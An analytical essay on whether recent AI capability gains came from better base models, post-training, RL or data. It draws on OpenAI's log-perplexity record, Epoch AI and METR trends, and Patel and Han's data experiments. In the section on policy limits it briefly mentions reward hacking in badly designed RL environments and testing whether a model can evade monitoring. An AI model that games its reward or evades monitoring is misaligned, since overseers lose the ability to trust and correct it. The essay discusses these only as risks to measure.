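The best public evidence is a record that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published in November 2026. It gives the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 on a text that was not in their training data. Log-perplexity is the logarithm of perplexity, which Yue and colleagues used to measure how unlikely a solution was under a model. It is averaged over tokens, and a lower score means better predictions, down to 0 for a model that gives every correct token a probability of 1. Pretraining reduces this same quantity, usually called the loss.

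GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that produced OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs in 2026 about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability (the geometric mean) of the correct next token was 37% for GPT-3.5 (e^−0.99), 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the 2026 model.

These small differences compound over a text. A drop of 0.15 per token makes a 100-token passage e^15, or about 3.3 million, times more probable. If the ten hardest tokens accounted for the whole improvement, each would become about 4.5 times more probable. The test text is existing code, so a model's chance of solving a new problem may not rise by the same factor. But a modest fall in the average could still make a very rare solution common enough for sampling and RL to find.

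The score can never reach zero, because nobody can predict every name a programmer will choose. OpenAI does not know the lowest possible score. If it is 0.6, the avoidable part of the loss fell by about half between GPT-4 and the 2026 model, from 0.31 to 0.16. If it is 0.3, that part fell by a quarter. OpenAI expects that, as the score nears its minimum, ever smaller improvements will correspond to larger gains in ability.

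### Three years on nearly the same base

Log-perplexity hardly changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 (December 2025). Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared pretraining loss with the capabilities of finished models, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. The table gives the figures for OpenAI's models, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

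| Model | Log-perplexity of the base model | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3, but not GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 had the best base model of the four and scored 10 points above GPT-4o. o3 had practically the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 22 points higher. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to RL. Anthropic's models show a smaller version of the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

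METR's estimates of how long a programming task a model can complete, measured by the time a person would need, show the same thing. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. Task length grew eightfold from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, while log-perplexity fell by 0.08. It grew 45-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while log-perplexity barely fell. Gains continued to the end of the period when log-perplexity was flat. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 Pro scored 150.3 in October 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 in December.

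Progress even sped up while OpenAI's loss was flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the speedup starting in April 2024. METR's task lengths also began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Epoch AI connects both changes with reasoning models and heavier use of RL. The timing matches only roughly, since the full version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, came out in December 2024.

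An exception supports this explanation. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress sped up on three of four measures but continued at a constant rate on the fourth, which is based on the benchmark WeirdML V2. That benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and allows no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that RL had not focused on work under such limits. Better base models would probably have sped up progress on this benchmark too.

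These figures suggest that base models at GPT-4's level had a large elicitation gap, and that developers spent three years closing it. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 could already make good use of chain-of-thought reasoning, which led the company to train later models specifically to reason this way.

However, the flat line does not prove that all of the gain came from latent capabilities. Reasoning models use much more computation on each answer, and RL may have created some abilities, as it seems to have done in some tests on small models. The base models may also have changed in ways the measure did not capture. If OpenAI added more mathematics to the pretraining data, for example, a model could become better at mathematics without becoming better at predicting code.

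### The steep fall in 2026

METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's record of log-perplexity. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model, so that model did not cause the apparent acceleration.

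The new abilities appeared during this second period. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. When it upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, the model began solving one problem after another that OpenAI's researchers had long thought about. OpenAI also links losses below 0.8 to new abilities in cybersecurity.

This suggests that elicitation from the older base models had been near its limit on these problems. OpenAI had strong reasons to get results from those models and already had RL and long reasoning. If the solutions were latent in a base model at 0.90, OpenAI had failed to bring them out in more than a year of trying.

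An upgrade changes more than the base model, which weakens this argument. The newer system probably also had more RL, better practice tasks and more computation for each problem. OpenAI also acknowledges that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. It now expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. At the rate METR measured, loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months. A surge of new abilities there would support OpenAI's account, although the prediction is vague enough to be easily fulfilled.

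Post-training also kept improving models in 2026. GPT-5.5, released in April, had roughly the same log-perplexity as GPT-4.5, released more than a year earlier. Yet GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 on Epoch AI's index, well above GPT-5's 150.0. Post-training could still raise OpenAI's scores on ordinary benchmarks, even if it was near a ceiling on open mathematical problems.

A stronger base model can also make the same training tasks more useful. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the old model gets each one right 85% of the time. It completes the task in about 0.03% of attempts, and only 2% of 64-rollout batches contain a success. If a new base model gets each step right 92% of the time, it completes the task in 1.5% of attempts, and 63% of batches contain a success. The developer's tasks have not changed, but the new model can now learn from them through RL. The final improvement depends on both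 the base model and the tasks, and there is no unique way to divide the credit between them.

### Doubts about the curve

OpenAI measured its models on its own code, a fixed text that the models did not train on. But code is only one kind of writing, and training on more of it should make models better at predicting code whether or not they become better at law or biology. OpenAI notes the reverse problem for GPT-2 and GPT-3, which trained on so little code that their scores on it would be a poor measure of their general ability.

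The test text may also favour newer models if earlier models wrote part of it, because newer models that write in a similar style might predict it well. AI now writes much of the code at leading laboratories, so whether this happened depends on when OpenAI collected the text.

The test set is also small, which makes the exact shape of the curve less certain. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden bend is an artefact of the measurement. Microsoft tested its own MAI-2 base model on the same text and reported 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol and well below the old level of about 0.90. This result from a second company makes a purely accidental bend less likely, but a bias towards models that train on a lot of code, or on code written by AI, could affect both companies' results.

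A separate problem is that the flat part of the curve may understate progress. GPT-4o and its successors use a different tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this. Suppose GPT-4 predicts a file of 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If a new tokenizer divides the same file into 950 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well still has a total loss of 910, but its average is now 0.96. A newer model with a published score of 0.904 would then have improved by more than 0.05, although the curve shows a fall of only 0.006. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the file would avoid the problem, because the number of bytes doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

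So the base models may have improved more between 2023 and 2025 than the curve suggests. This would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again, to one with shorter tokens. Microsoft's model uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI's, so its score is directly comparable.

Even a perfect measurement of loss would not reflect much of what makes a finished model capable. As OpenAI says, chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its loss. This matters for policy because OpenAI proposes that developers agree on limits based partly on log-perplexity, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better. A log-perplexity limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

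Kaplan therefore considers loss useful for research but not enough on its own to set a limit. According to IT之家, Kaplan also warns that such a limit would encourage developers to rely more on RL, where badly designed environments can lead to reward hacking. Kaplan prefers to combine tests of finished models, outside audits, and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring.

### What improved the base models?

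A better base model can come from more computation, better training methods or better data. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes how loss usually follows a predictable power law, falling as developers increase model size, data and computation. Each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by about the same percentage, so the absolute drop gets smaller each time. The acceleration in 2026 therefore needs an explanation.

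Computation alone is probably not enough. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining computation as earlier models, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Its loss was 3.7% below GPT-4's. If each further factor of ten had the same effect, a model would need roughly 50,000 times GPT-4's computation to reach 0.76. This estimate rests on only two models and is very sensitive to the tokenizer. If a fair figure for GPT-4 is 0.96, as in the example above, the answer drops to about 360 times, which is still a very large increase. According to IT之家, Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, many with far fewer. Much of the improvement probably came from better methods or data.

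gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a simpler explanation than a lasting acceleration. OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years. Then a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, brought together two years of research at once, as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it. OpenAI could also use computing power that had accumulated in the meantime. gw thinks METR should have treated this as the default explanation. OpenAI's own account is similar. It attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only a smaller part to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models.

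If gw is right, the steep fall should slow once OpenAI has caught up, but the fall could continue if AI is speeding up pretraining research. Either way, we cannot tell from the curve how much of the improvement came from data.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured the contribution of data directly, but on a much smaller scale. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The first collection was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and the last ones were much larger and more carefully filtered. They then trained models using different combinations of recipe and collection and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

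Better data reduced the computation needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 44, and data accounts for about two-thirds of that reduction on a logarithmic scale. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent. Adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores, so good data helped old recipes almost as much as new ones.

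The largest of these models used 10^19 operations, and frontier models can use millions of times more. Patel and Han explain why the result may not hold at that scale. A small model has little capacity, so careful selection of its data matters a lot. A large one may do better with more data of lower average quality, because strict filtering leaves so little text that the model must train on it many times. They also think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which an experiment with small runs can't measure.

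### Patel's case for data

Patel argues more broadly in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* that AI has improved mainly because developers supplied more and better data, and that it is unclear whether models have become much better at learning from a given amount. Patel counts RL as a way of making data, because it uses computation to find good attempts for the model to learn from. RL works only if the model already has some chance of success, so developers also need large numbers of expert demonstrations in every field.

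One of Patel's arguments compares models with people. By adulthood, a person has heard and read about 200 million words or tokens. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, which is at least 50,000 times as many. Some people reply that larger models learn more from each example, so the gap may close as models grow. A common form of the scaling law, known as Chinchilla, allows a check:

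L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the floor. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. The published exponents are about α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. When a developer splits a computing budget optimally between size and data, the size term is β/α, or about 0.82, times the data term.

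An infinitely large model would remove the size term. The data term could then grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the loss, so the developer could cut the data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Dwarkesh Podcast rounds this to 10. Making current models larger therefore cannot close a 50,000-fold gap. This is a good argument that people learn more efficiently. It is weaker evidence that data caused recent progress, because a system can need a lot of data even if its latest gains came from something else.

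Patel also points to how quickly competitors catch up. Epoch AI found that open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. Other companies can collect a model's outputs and train on them, but they can't copy its architecture or training settings this way. Patel reasons that catching up should be harder if those hidden details drove most progress.

But the outputs also depend on the original model's architecture and pretraining. Once a strong base model has produced a good solution, others can copy it without the advances that made it possible. Competitors can also learn from published research and from people who change jobs. The short gap therefore shows that much of a model's ability is easy to copy once it exists, but it doesn't show that data was the main reason the ability appeared.

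Patel's position is also partly compatible with Pachocki's, because they compare different things. Patel compares data with better algorithms, while Pachocki compares pretraining with the training that follows. A base model that improved because of better pretraining data would support both positions. They disagree more clearly about RL. Pachocki thinks post-training mostly harnesses what pretraining created, while Patel considers the data that RL produces a main source of the improvement.

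### Would better data cause a jump?

Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2025 that a sudden improvement in the quality of practice tasks is unlikely to produce a sudden improvement in models, even if good tasks are scarce. His reason was that developers have been improving their RL environments for years, so the existing rate of progress already includes the benefit.

Suppose a capability score rises by 10 points a year and 4 of those points come from better environments. If environments improve by the same amount the next year, the score rises by another 10 points. For it to rise by 14, environments would have to contribute 8 points instead of 4. A developer who announces much better environments may therefore only be describing the improvement needed to stay on trend.

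The acceleration in 2024 limits the scope of this argument. Progress on Epoch AI's index nearly doubled in speed at about the time developers increased their use of RL, which changed the kind of training data they used. New data can apparently change the trend when it makes a new form of training work. Greenblatt's argument applies better to gradual improvements in a form of training that developers already use heavily than to a new method, such as one that lets models learn from everyday work.

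Automation could also speed up the supply of data. Patel and Han cite Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in pretraining data look like work automated researchers could do by trial and error, training models on different selections of text and keeping the selection that worked best. Progress would then rise above the old trend, though perhaps gradually, as AI took over more of the work.

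### What would count against each position

The most informative experiment would separate the effect of the base model from that of post-training. A company could take a base model from 2024, at about 0.90, and one from late 2026, at about 0.76, and give each both the older and the newer post-training, with the same tools and the same amount of computation per problem. Patel and Han used this approach for recipes and text. OpenAI has probably kept the necessary models, but it has not published such a comparison.

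If the older base model solved the open mathematical problems after receiving the newer post-training, Pachocki's explanation of the 2026 results would be wrong. The model would have had the latent ability to solve them since 2024, and better training would have elicited it. If the older base still failed with the newer post-training, while the newer base succeeded even with the older post-training, the progress would have come mostly from the base model. If only the newer base with the newer post-training succeeded, both improvements would have been necessary.

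Pachocki's use of log-perplexity implies that base models with equal scores should reach similar levels of performance after the same post-training. A large difference would mean that the score misses something important about what a base model contains. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 doesn't test this, because their post-training was very different. A test would also need a fixed limit on post-training, because otherwise a defender of the claim could call every later gain latent, and no result could count against the claim.

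A large gain with unchanged data would be the strongest evidence against Patel's view that models have made little progress in learning efficiently. A developer could test this by training a model on its 2023 collection of text with 2026 methods and the same amount of computation as before. If log-perplexity fell most of the way to 0.76, better algorithms would explain more of the recent progress than better data. A frontier model that learned an unfamiliar profession from a few dozen examples would also count against Patel's view.

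A sudden rise well above the trend, soon after a developer improved its environments, would count against Greenblatt, but only if the base model and the amount of RL compute stayed the same, since a change in either could also cause the rise. The 2026 breakthroughs don't meet this condition because OpenAI's base models were improving quickly at the same time.
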